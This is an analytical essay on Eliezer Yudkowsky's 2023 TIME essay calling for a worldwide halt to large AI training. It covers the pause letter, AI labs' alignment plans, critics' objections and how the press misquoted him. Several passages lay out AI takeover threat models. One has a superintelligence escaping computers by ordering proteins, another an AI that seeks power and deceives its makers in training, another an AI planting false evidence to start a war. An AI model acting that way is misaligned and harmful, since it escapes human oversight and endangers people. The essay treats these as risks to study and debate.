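# "We are not prepared... There is no plan": Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay on shutting down AI

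## What did Yudkowsky write, and what prompted it?

On 29 March 2023 the American news magazine TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about the dangers of artificial intelligence for some twenty years. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, would most likely kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it under present conditions. He concluded that governments should stop the training of large AI systems everywhere. About halfway through the essay, he writes of humanity's readiness, "We are not prepared. We are not on course to be prepared in any ..."

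The popular short form, "We are not prepared... There is no plan", omits the middle sentence, the only one of the three that makes a forecast. In that sentence, Yudkowsky says the world will not be prepared in time if everyone carries on as before, while the other two describe only the situation in March 2023. He doesn't say whose plan is missing. He could mean a company's plan for its own product, a government's plan, or a plan for humanity as a whole.

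### The author

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979 and is self-taught; he attended neither high school nor college. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. TIME introduced him as a decision theorist who led research at MIRI and had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most of the mental work a human can do, whereas earlier programs each did one narrow task. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend.

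### GPT-4 and the pause letter

In mid-March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that did very well on standardized tests for people. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Yudkowsky was answering. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Training is the long computation, on many specialized chips, that produces an AI model.) The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".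 In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff added that they were not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, along with Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Business Insider counted 1,125 names in an early report. The institute's page now shows 31,810.

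That page is also dated 22 March, which does not fit the other evidence. Stein-Perlman shared the text on a forum early on 29 March, in *FLI open letter* (2023). *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, gives the 29th as the day he signed. Yudkowsky also writes that the letter was "published today". The letter seems to have become public about a week after the date on the page, and Yudkowsky replied within a day.

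The pause letter already contained much of the language people now associate with Yudkowsky. Its signatories wrote that the level of planning and management advanced AI demands "is not happening", and they ended by asking society not to "rush unprepared into a fall". Yudkowsky agreed that the world had neither planned nor prepared, but he differed with them over how bad that was and how long it would take to fix. He called a six-month moratorium better than none and said he respected everyone who had signed, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He also thought the signatories were wrong to focus on the point at which AI competes with humans, because he was worried about what happens after it surpasses them.

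### The essay from beginning to end

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that nobody can calculate in advance where the important thresholds in AI development are, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. If somebody builds a superintelligence under anything like current conditions, he expects everyone to die, and he calls this "the obvious thing that would happen." He grants that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, but says it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight. It would probably also take a different sort of machine from the present ones, which consist of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

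The AI Yudkowsky describes is indifferent to people rather than hostile, and it can use their atoms for something else. His comparisons for the resulting conflict include a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He asks readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks at millions of times human speed. It would at first be confined to computers, but he doubts it would stay there, since laboratories already accept DNA sequences by email and send back proteins.

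The word "plan" first comes up here, when he writes that nobody has proposed a plan for building such a thing and surviving. OpenAI's declared intention was to have some future AI "do our AI alignment homework", and he thinks that merely hearing this should make a sensible person panic. He says DeepMind, Google's laboratory, has "no plan at all". When he writes a few paragraphs later that there is no plan, he must mean that nobody had a plan he would expect people to survive, since he has already described OpenAI's.

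Yudkowsky then says that the danger does not depend on whether AI systems are self-aware, but that nobody knows how to find out whether they are. After one more jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he says, people would no longer be able to say even that they are "probably not" self-aware. He turns next to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who had said in February that the company's new Bing search engine would make Google dance. Yudkowsky saw in the remark a gap between how seriously people were taking the problem and how seriously they had needed to take it for thirty years. "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months," he writes.

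More than sixty years passed between the first work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thinks making superintelligence safe, meaning only that it does not kill everybody, could take at least half as long. That would be thirty years or more of work, compared with a pause of six months. The work also has to succeed on what he elsewhere calls the first critical try, the first attempt at superintelligence, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. He compares the standards of AI developers with those of engineers who build a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, and says the whole field would have to close the next day if it were held to the engineers' standards.

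The three sentences come directly after the bridge comparison, so "prepared" here means prepared to get superintelligence right at the first attempt, with the rigour engineers apply to structures that must not fall down. In the next sentence, Yudkowsky gives the reason he found most pressing, that progress in capabilities (what AI systems can do) was running "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment and in understanding what happens inside those systems. He ends the paragraph by predicting that if people go ahead, everyone will die.

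Yudkowsky reports that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would carry on without them. People outside the industry tend to suggest, when they first hear of the danger, that perhaps nobody should build AGI, and this gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He quotes an email his partner sent him on 16 March, which says she was overwhelmed by seeing GPT-4's test results on the same day that a child named Nina lost a tooth. He writes that when insiders are grieving over a daughter who may not grow up, the time for tactical bargaining over a six-month moratorium has passed. He would support such a moratorium if it were part of a plan for Earth to survive, but "There isn't any such plan."

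He then sets out what he thinks governments would have to do:

- Halt all new large training runs, worldwide and with no end date. Governments and militaries get no exemption.
- Shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train the most powerful systems.
- Set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years as training methods become more efficient.
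- Track every GPU sold.
- Sign multinational agreements at once, so that the forbidden work does not simply move to another country.
- Enforce all this by force if necessary, up to an airstrike on a rogue data centre and at some risk of nuclear war.

He might allow one exception, for AIs that learn only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, aren't trained on text from the internet, and never reach the point of talking or planning. He would give up that exception if it complicated matters. He adds that if the United States goes first, China must be able to see that it isn't seeking an advantage. The last item on the list started a separate dispute. The others are strict but incomplete, because Yudkowsky doesn't give a figure for the ceiling, define how big a "large" cluster is, or name a body to do the tracking.

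The essay closes with a refrain that readers often confuse with the three sentences. After "Shut it all down," Yudkowsky writes, "We are not ready. We are not on track to be significantly readier in ..." This is close in meaning to the earlier passage but worded differently, and it doesn't mention a plan. Its forecast is slightly softer, since "significantly readier" allows for a little progress. A quotation that combines "We are not ready" with "There is no plan" takes its sentences from different parts of the essay.

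### How the text has travelled

TIME put Yudkowsky's essay online at 6:01 p.m. New York time. At least one bibliography lists it under a different title, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, with the same date.

Members of LessWrong and of the EA Forum, a site for people in the effective altruism movement, shared and discussed the article. Both sites later reposted the full text because TIME charged for access in some countries and surrounded the piece with advertisements. Yudkowsky also wanted a copy on MIRI's blog. The reposts end with notes he had written on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, which were not part of the TIME essay. In them he defends his frankness about force and corrects a reading of the passage on nuclear war. He also writes, "I expect that we all die," and calls his proposal a last resort that he does not think governments will adopt.

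### Earlier versions of the thought

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford whom Yudkowsky's early work had influenced, made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he likens humans to small children playing with a bomb and says that they are "not ready now" for superintelligence and "will not be ready for a long time." *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary, places the image on pages 259 and 260, near the end of the book. Like Yudkowsky's first two sentences, Bostrom's remark covers first the present and then the future. But Bostrom implies that people will eventually be ready and, according to the summary, asks them to be as competent as they can, while Yudkowsky compares the time needed with a deadline and asks them to stop.

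On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title and one of the answers were April Fools' jokes, but the pessimism was sincere. Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summed up the post's first claim as being that alignment is so hard that humanity will very probably not survive, and that nobody has a workable strategy or "is on track to find one". The reply rejects the post's framing as demotivating, so its summary is evidence only of how one reader understood Yudkowsky. Still, that reader found in the post the claims that there was no plan and little prospect of getting one, a year before TIME printed them.

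The closest forerunner is MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published that June, which is Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Item 42 opens with "There's no plan." He writes that surviving worlds have by this stage had a written plan for decades, and that the plan is not secret. In this world, he says, every proposed plan fails as soon as he points out its flaws, and most organisations do not know that they need one. Item 43 adds that in surviving worlds the key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. The plan he describes as missing is the world's, and this is probably the best guide to what he means by "There is no plan" in TIME, where he does not explain the phrase.

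The version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI last updated in May 2025 has a shorter final part, which omits item 42 but keeps the remark that surviving worlds have plans. An early passage resembles the middle sentence of the three, describing the listed problems as ones "we are not on course to solve in practice in time". Yudkowsky also explains there that a simple agreement not to build AGI would fail because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so restraint by the big developers would only delay it. He makes an exception for a severe worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software.

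In TIME, Yudkowsky tries to describe that exception by demanding a ban that covers every country and a ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms improve. He was therefore repeating an old diagnosis in 2023 and adding a public call for governments to act on it. MIRI also shifted toward public advocacy. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) told supporters that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time.

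## What do the three sentences claim, and does the argument for them hold?

Yudkowsky's three sentences make different kinds of claim. "We are not prepared" describes the situation when he wrote. The second sentence is a forecast, and its truth depends on how fast people are working and how long they have. "There is no plan" is a claim that something does not exist, so one good counterexample would refute it.

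Any one of the three sentences could be false while the other two were true. A city with an excellent evacuation plan but no buses and no money to buy any has a plan, but it is neither prepared nor on course to be. The forecast that we won't be prepared in time could be false if researchers without a plan found a method by trial and error. It is hardest to see how "We are not prepared" could be the only false sentence, because people who are already prepared would normally count as on course. This could happen if the safety methods of 2023 were, by luck, good enough for a superintelligence built with the techniques of 2023. Humanity would then be prepared, but it might stop being prepared when the techniques changed, with no plan for replacing the methods.

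### The argument in steps

In the paragraphs around the three sentences, Yudkowsky gave TIME's readers four premises, though he didn't number them:

1. Progress in capabilities is running far ahead of progress in alignment and in understanding what happens inside AI systems.
2. AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long.
3. The first critical try at superintelligence allows no second.
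4. AI developers fall short of the rigour that engineers apply to an ordinary road bridge.

Yudkowsky bases his claim that nobody is prepared on the low standard of engineering and the lack of a second chance. He supports the forecast with the thirty-year estimate and the fact that capabilities are ahead of alignment. None of these four points is about whether a plan exists. His claim that there is no plan relies on an earlier paragraph about OpenAI and DeepMind, which readers can check against what those companies had published.

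The forecast also depends on a date that Yudkowsky leaves out, because thirty years of work is a problem only if superintelligence arrives sooner. In an April 2023 TED talk, he offered a "wild guess" that it was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as large as the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-4. A number of breakthroughs doesn't convert into years. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, comes closer to giving a date. Anthropic's staff put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. That chance is high enough to make a thirty-year job alarming, but it doesn't establish that superintelligence will arrive before the work is done.

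### Thirty years against six months

Half of 60 years is 30 years, or 360 months, so a six-month pause would have covered one sixtieth of the work. Starting the count in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, gives 67 years and a half of about 33. The exact figure hardly matters for the comparison with the pause. If Yudkowsky's estimate were ten times too high, the work would still take three years and the pause would cover a sixth of it. (The signatories of the pause letter had never promised to solve alignment in six months.)

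His forecast is much more sensitive to the same error, because three years of work might easily be finished before anyone builds a superintelligence, while thirty years of work might not.

Yudkowsky bases the estimate on an analogy, taking the time that one hard problem needed and supposing that another will need at least half as much. He doesn't say why he chose half rather than a tenth or double, and he hedges with "could very reasonably". Calendar years are a poor measure of research, since far more people with far better computers were working on AI in 2023 than in 1956. It is also unclear when the thirty years begin. Yudkowsky had worked on alignment since 2001, and if those 22 years counted in full, only eight would remain. He evidently gives them little credit, since he told the TED audience, "I consider myself to have failed."

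Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, draws a different lesson from that failure. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, points out that society had spent very little total effort on alignment. He adds that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its lack of success is weak evidence of how hard this one is. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. Given the evidence in 2023, that seems right to me, so thirty years is one guess among many.

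### What would count as a plan

At TED, Yudkowsky said there was "nothing resembling a real engineering plan for us surviving that I could critique." A plan he could critique would have to be specific enough for a critic to find the step where it fails. MIRI had explained the idea at more length four months earlier in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022). Rob Bensinger wrote there that nobody should expect events to follow a plan, but that a plan is useful because it makes a project put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and revise them. The plan may branch where its makers are unsure, and they may keep sensitive parts vague, but a promise to build AGI and be especially conscientious about it would not be enough.

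By that standard OpenAI had a plan, and Yudkowsky had agreed that it did. Bensinger was writing on behalf of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both thought OpenAI's approach was wrong but strongly supported its decision to publish a plan. Yudkowsky's impression was that DeepMind and Anthropic had no plan, not even a secret one. Bensinger cautioned that he hadn't checked this with either company, and Soares guessed that people inside them had pieces of plans that the organisations hadn't agreed on. When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, a staff member replied that it didn't currently have one. Yudkowsky told the TED audience much the same about himself, and called his proposed ban on large training runs "my best bad take".

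"Plan" can mean at least three things here. It can be a research agenda, which lists problems and the methods a team will try on them. It can be a company policy, which sets out how a firm intends to behave. Or it can be an engineering plan, which gives the steps to a working result and reasons to expect each step to work. If the first critical try is also the only one, people need those reasons before they begin.

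### What the laboratories had published by March 2023

Yudkowsky's remark about AI doing "our AI alignment homework" fits the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. In the first step, people rate a model's answers, and OpenAI trains the model toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT this way, and people preferred it to an untuned model a hundred times larger. But the method assumes that people can judge the answers, and they won't be able to once the tasks get hard enough. In the second step, AI systems therefore help the judges. In one OpenAI experiment, people found 50 percent more flaws in a model's summaries when the model also wrote criticisms of them. In the third step, AI systems would do the alignment research, and humans would mostly review it. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected this to be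 feasible because they thought checking research was much easier than producing it, and because a narrow research system should be easier to align than a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's paraphrase is rude but fair, since OpenAI did hope to hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor" of alignment research. OpenAI also admitted that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working indefinitely as AI advanced, and that the least capable AI able to help might already be too dangerous to use. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a post in which Leike had conceded that a system that can do alignment research may be close in design to one that speeds up AI progress even more. OpenAI had stated its assumptions clearly enough for critics to attack them, but had not given reasons to expect success on the first critical try.

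OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which chief executive Sam Altman wrote in February 2023, is a company policy. Altman wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. This directly addresses the problem of the first critical try, because he hoped to replace one enormous test with many small ones. He also favoured independent audits and thought AGI projects might need to slow down together at critical moments. But he named no test result or capability level at which OpenAI would stop, and wrote only that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift "at some point". Scott Alexander's response, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to do an amazing job at some indefinite time in the future.

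The charge that DeepMind had "no plan at all" is harder to defend. On 7 March, 22 days before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, members of the company's alignment team posted slides titled *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, a title they later called poorly chosen. They feared that training would produce an AI that secretly seeks power, either because its makers rewarded the wrong behaviour or because it learned a goal that matched theirs only during training. They planned to find where training starts to go wrong, for instance by rewarding deception, and to redirect it there. Some of the team worked on better human oversight, and others on detecting danger by examining a model's internal reasoning or testing its capabilities. They hoped to keep training from producing a misaligned superintelligence, and didn't expect their techniques to withstand one.

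Yudkowsky's words are wrong about the team, which clearly had a strategy. They are closer to the truth about DeepMind as a company, because the slides came with a disclaimer that DeepMind did not officially endorse them and that they were not a detailed or complete plan.

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention Anthropic, whose statement of 8 March is openly sceptical of plans. In it, the company quotes the maxim that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless" and calls its own plans short-term bets. Anthropic described three possibilities rather than betting on one view of how hard alignment is. Existing methods might already be nearly sufficient, safety might take a large but feasible scientific effort, or it might be essentially impossible. In the last case, the company saw its job as gathering the evidence and warning the world so that it could stop. Anthropic therefore had a research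 agenda and a policy to go with it, but it also wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless.

"There is no plan" was literally false in March 2023. If it meant that nobody had an engineering plan with good reasons to expect survival, it was true of all four documents, and their authors largely admitted this. Christiano, who was far more hopeful, agreed that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration.

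### Learning before the critical try

The most important disagreement about the argument is probably over how much people can learn from weaker systems. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) places the first critical try at the point when somebody first operates an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. Christiano accepts that alignment has to be right on that occasion, but he objects to the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach anyone about alignment. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

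Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal by building small models that fail in the relevant ways and testing remedies on them. In his view, they can also study in advance how an AI might behave well to deceive its makers. By the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, he argues, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research, so the thirty years it might take could shrink along with the time available.

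Yudkowsky does need some version of the further claim. At TED he said that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous would be "meaningfully different" from less intelligent ones, so a clever idea that worked on earlier systems could fail. He made the point more carefully in a comment on Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. He denies believing that anyone can solve alignment on paper, and says that even with safe attempts on weaker systems, guessing the answer is "still impossibly hard". He wants humanity to stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before going on. The dispute is therefore about how much people can learn from weaker systems, and neither man offers a measurement of that.

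Kosoy, who leans toward Yudkowsky's side, recalls another of his arguments. If the designers of a rocket overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unusually fuel-efficient. When people are aiming at a narrow target, what they don't know is more likely to hurt than help. This is a good reason to worry, but we can't infer from it how fast people will learn what they don't know.

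If Christiano is right, the forecast loses much of its support, but the claim that nobody is prepared does not. He agrees that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder", even if the scientific one is manageable. He also doubts that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants. Kosoy interprets Christiano as saying that there is a plan, which is to make current machine-learning methods safe by improving them step by step.

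### Preparing by building

OpenAI and Anthropic rejected the idea that people should finish preparing before they build. Anthropic argued that many serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without such systems to study. If so, thirty years of work under a ban might achieve much less than Yudkowsky supposed. The comparison with bridges has a similar weakness, since engineers learned much of their rigour from bridges that collapsed.

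But engineers could see those bridges fall, and most of them survived to study the wreckage. Anthropic acknowledged that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. OpenAI's researchers warned that most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be useful if AI development changed suddenly. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now sees AGI as a continuous process. Gradual progress would give people more chances to learn, but it would not remove the critical try. Christiano expects gradual progress and still accepts that premise, because gradual progress can also pass the point at which AI systems are able to overpower people.

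Anyone who prepares by building therefore needs a rule for when to stop. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. None of the four documents set a threshold at which a company would have to stop.

### Assertion and argument

Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence would not care about people and would win any conflict, but he mostly illustrates these claims with comparisons rather than arguing for them. Christiano made the same complaint about the much longer *AGI Ruin*, which he thought raised many good considerations but also made confident assertions that went well beyond its arguments. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in an interview that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals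 by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

Part of the reply is that fuller arguments exist elsewhere. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat any human player within three days, without seeing a human game. It also cites the speed of transistors, which can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that they would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. The evidence about Go and speed makes the first claim fairly strong, but it has little bearing on what goals an AI would have, which is where Shah disagrees.

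The three sentences don't depend on most of this argument. Yudkowsky needs every step of it for his prediction that everyone will die, but people can be unprepared for something that is merely plausible. He told the TED audience that they didn't have to believe his exact predictions, only to expect that things would not "work great" on the first critical try. Shah could accept that nobody was prepared in 2023 and still reject the prediction of extinction. The forecast that we won't be prepared in time needs more support, because it depends on how quickly researchers learn and how soon superintelligence arrives, and Yudkowsky gave TIME's readers very little evidence about either.

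## How was the essay received, quoted and misquoted?

Yudkowsky's warning reached the White House within a day. On Thursday 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. He then turned to the TIME essay. According to the White House transcript, he told her that an expert from MIRI "says that if there is not an indefinite pause on AI development", then "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?"

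Jean-Pierre answered five times that there was a "comprehensive process". She also pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. Fox News explained that the blueprint sets out five principles for protecting the public's rights when organisations use automated systems, covering matters such as data privacy and discrimination by algorithms. Superintelligence is a different problem, and Jean-Pierre didn't say what the process would do about it. Fox News put the question to the National Security Council and had received no answer after more than 24 hours. In the briefing room, Jean-Pierre thanked Doocy "for the drama" and moved on to a reporter who wanted to ask about "a little more serious topic", an American journalist detained by Russia.

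The six words Doocy marked as a quotation are Yudkowsky's, but Doocy changed the condition attached to them. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances. In Doocy's version, everyone dies if there is no pause. That would be false if companies carried on without a pause and nobody managed to build a superintelligence, an outcome compatible with Yudkowsky's sentence. Still, Doocy's version is close to the essay's ending, where Yudkowsky drops "most likely" and writes that everyone will die "if we go ahead on this".

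Fox News printed Yudkowsky's full sentence beside Doocy's question. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, put Doocy's paraphrase inside the quotation marks, so readers of The Independent would have taken the whole threat for Yudkowsky's own words. Asher also confused the pause letter with something MIRI had sent. Both Asher and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* put the briefing on Friday. It must have been Thursday, 30 March, because Jean-Pierre said the pause letter was released "yesterday" and referred to 31 March, the Transgender Day of Visibility, as "tomorrow".

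### The lines that travelled

Journalists mostly quoted the prediction that everyone will die, the slogan "shut it all down" and the sentence about an airstrike. Bhaimiya's Business Insider article, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, used all three and put the slogan in its headline. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, based its headline on the airstrike sentence, and AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* also emphasizes the airstrike.

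Some writers made Yudkowsky's proposal sound more extreme when they repeated it. A Futurism reporter described his solution as "just shut it all down," then added "by any means necessary," a phrase Yudkowsky didn't write. Riccio, on the website of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, wrote that an expert thought bombing data centres was the only way to stop AI. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes only against clusters in countries outside the agreement he proposed.

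"There is no plan" was rarely quoted. Neither it nor the two sentences before it appear in the reports by Fox News, Mediaite, The Independent, Business Insider, Futurism or Vice, or in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column by the historian Niall Ferguson. A web search for the exact words finds only copies of the essay and SurvivalBlog's *The Editors' Quote of the Day*, which quotes the whole passage from the first critical try to "we are all going to die". In June 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation posted *AI Safety Expert*, which shares a video whose title says that nobody has a plan for AGI. The video lists the essay among its sources, but the wording is common enough to be a coincidence.

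This record is thin, and a search of that kind misses most podcasts and social media, where people may well have repeated the sentences. The written press, though, focused on the passage about force rather than the one about preparation, and that focus has lasted. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* summarises the essay and quotes only the words about the airstrike. Someone who knew the essay from the news in 2023 would have learned that Yudkowsky was willing to support an airstrike on a rogue data centre, but probably not that he thought humanity had no plan.

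### Did he call for nuclear strikes?

The most serious misreading is in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Its writer reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology." (The same article turns his ceiling on computing power into a ceiling on "power draw", or electricity.)

Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He also asked diplomats to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange." Vice's headline is a blunt but recognisable summary of this, but the sentence about threatening to nuke countries is wrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, defending the essay on the EA Forum, used terms close to the headline's when he said that Yudkowsky thought even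 a nuclear confrontation would be preferable.

Yudkowsky replied to his critics in two notes on the TIME essay. On 30 March he answered people who accused him of calling for violence. He argued that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had stated these consequences openly so that honest opponents could argue that they were too severe. He said that people normally use "violence" to mean unlawful force, though he didn't claim that lawful force is always right.

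In the note of 31 March, Yudkowsky explains that the allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre even if it belongs to a nuclear power that threatens to retaliate. He had in mind a nuclear exchange that the other country starts. He still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and sees no need for them against a building that ordinary bombs can destroy. He thinks both world wars began partly because it was unclear what countries would fight over, so he wants the allies to announce their intentions well in advance.

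Yudkowsky says his meaning would be clear from any plain reading to someone who hadn't already been misled. The essay is less clear than he claims. One of its defenders on the EA Forum had also supposed that enforcement might include nuclear weapons, and withdrew that reading after learning of Yudkowsky's clarification. The essay doesn't specify who would fire first.

In the same note, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory is doing something "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. The concession weakens his argument from the day before, because a country that never accepted the ban isn't breaking its own law, and bombing it is hard to describe as law enforcement. The case for the strike then rests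 on how great the danger is. He didn't expect governments to adopt the policy, but he thought a coalition might manage a ban without, for example, Russia, while a ban that required every country to join voluntarily would be impossible.

### Objections to what he did propose

Vice's writer read the passage correctly and still found it alarming, arguing that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, war would follow. The writer pointed out that Americans had just shot down a Chinese balloon and would hardly tolerate an airstrike on San Antonio. The writer also objected that nuclear weapons already exist, while the danger Yudkowsky wanted to prevent was hypothetical.

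To examine the threat in more detail, a member of the EA Forum imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic argued that the Americans would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would bring more ultimatums from China and other countries, and put the chance that they would comply below 1 percent. They would be more likely to hide their data centres and speed up their research, with less attention to safety. When the six months ran out, China could back down, having made matters worse, or attack and risk nuclear war.

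The critic acknowledged that Yudkowsky was proposing a treaty among many countries, not a sudden ultimatum from one, but said a nuclear power that refused to sign would bring back the same choice. The critic added that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending trillions on alignment research or cutting off a defiant country's supply of chips. And an AI that wanted to destroy humanity could plant false evidence of a secret cluster to trick the allies into starting the war.

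Defenders replied that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions long before they sent bombers. They also pointed out that neither the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site had led to a war. Other readers noted that Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so those examples are of limited use in judging the case that worries people most, a strike on a nuclear-armed country.

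Forum members also argued about probabilities. One thought the proposal made sense for somebody who was 99 percent sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for somebody who put the chance below 20 percent. Bensinger answered that even a 15 percent risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. He may be right, but whether the policy is a good one depends on how much it would change each risk. If the threat of force reduced a 15 percent risk of extinction to 10 percent, one would have to weigh those five percentage points against the added risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky estimated neither the reduction nor the added risk. By the critic's argument, the threat would probably achieve very little unless the allies carried it out, which is when the risk of war is greatest.

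### Columnists, developers and four friends

Ferguson took the essay seriously and quoted its prediction at length. He agreed that a six-month pause was too short, but gave a complete freeze "about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan", the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and an arms race followed. The treaty against biological weapons came into force in 1975, but the Soviets kept working on them. Ferguson thought AI would be even harder to stop because private companies do most of the research. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities only three.

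Ferguson also misread Yudkowsky on an important point. He wrote that the "only real difference" between Yudkowsky and the signatories of the pause letter was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could devise international regulation in half a year. Ferguson took being unprepared to mean having no rules, but the thirty years Yudkowsky mentioned were for the technical work of making a superintelligence safe, and regulation was meant to allow time for that work.

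Most of the critics Ferguson cited were less worried. Matt Parlmer, who founded a machine-tool company, called Yudkowsky and his allies "hardline anti-AI cultists" and said that a shutdown would deprive sick people of new treatments. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, thought they overstated the risks. The economist Tyler Cowen asked what anyone would have learned from a six-month halt to social media in 2006, and who would make Chinese companies stop. His first question is a good one for the signatories of the pause letter, but it is hardly an objection to Yudkowsky's position, since he also thought six months would achieve too little. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, argued that restraining responsible developers would leave the field to worse ones. Ferguson noted that AI's defenders tended to have money in it and that most of them admitted there was some risk.

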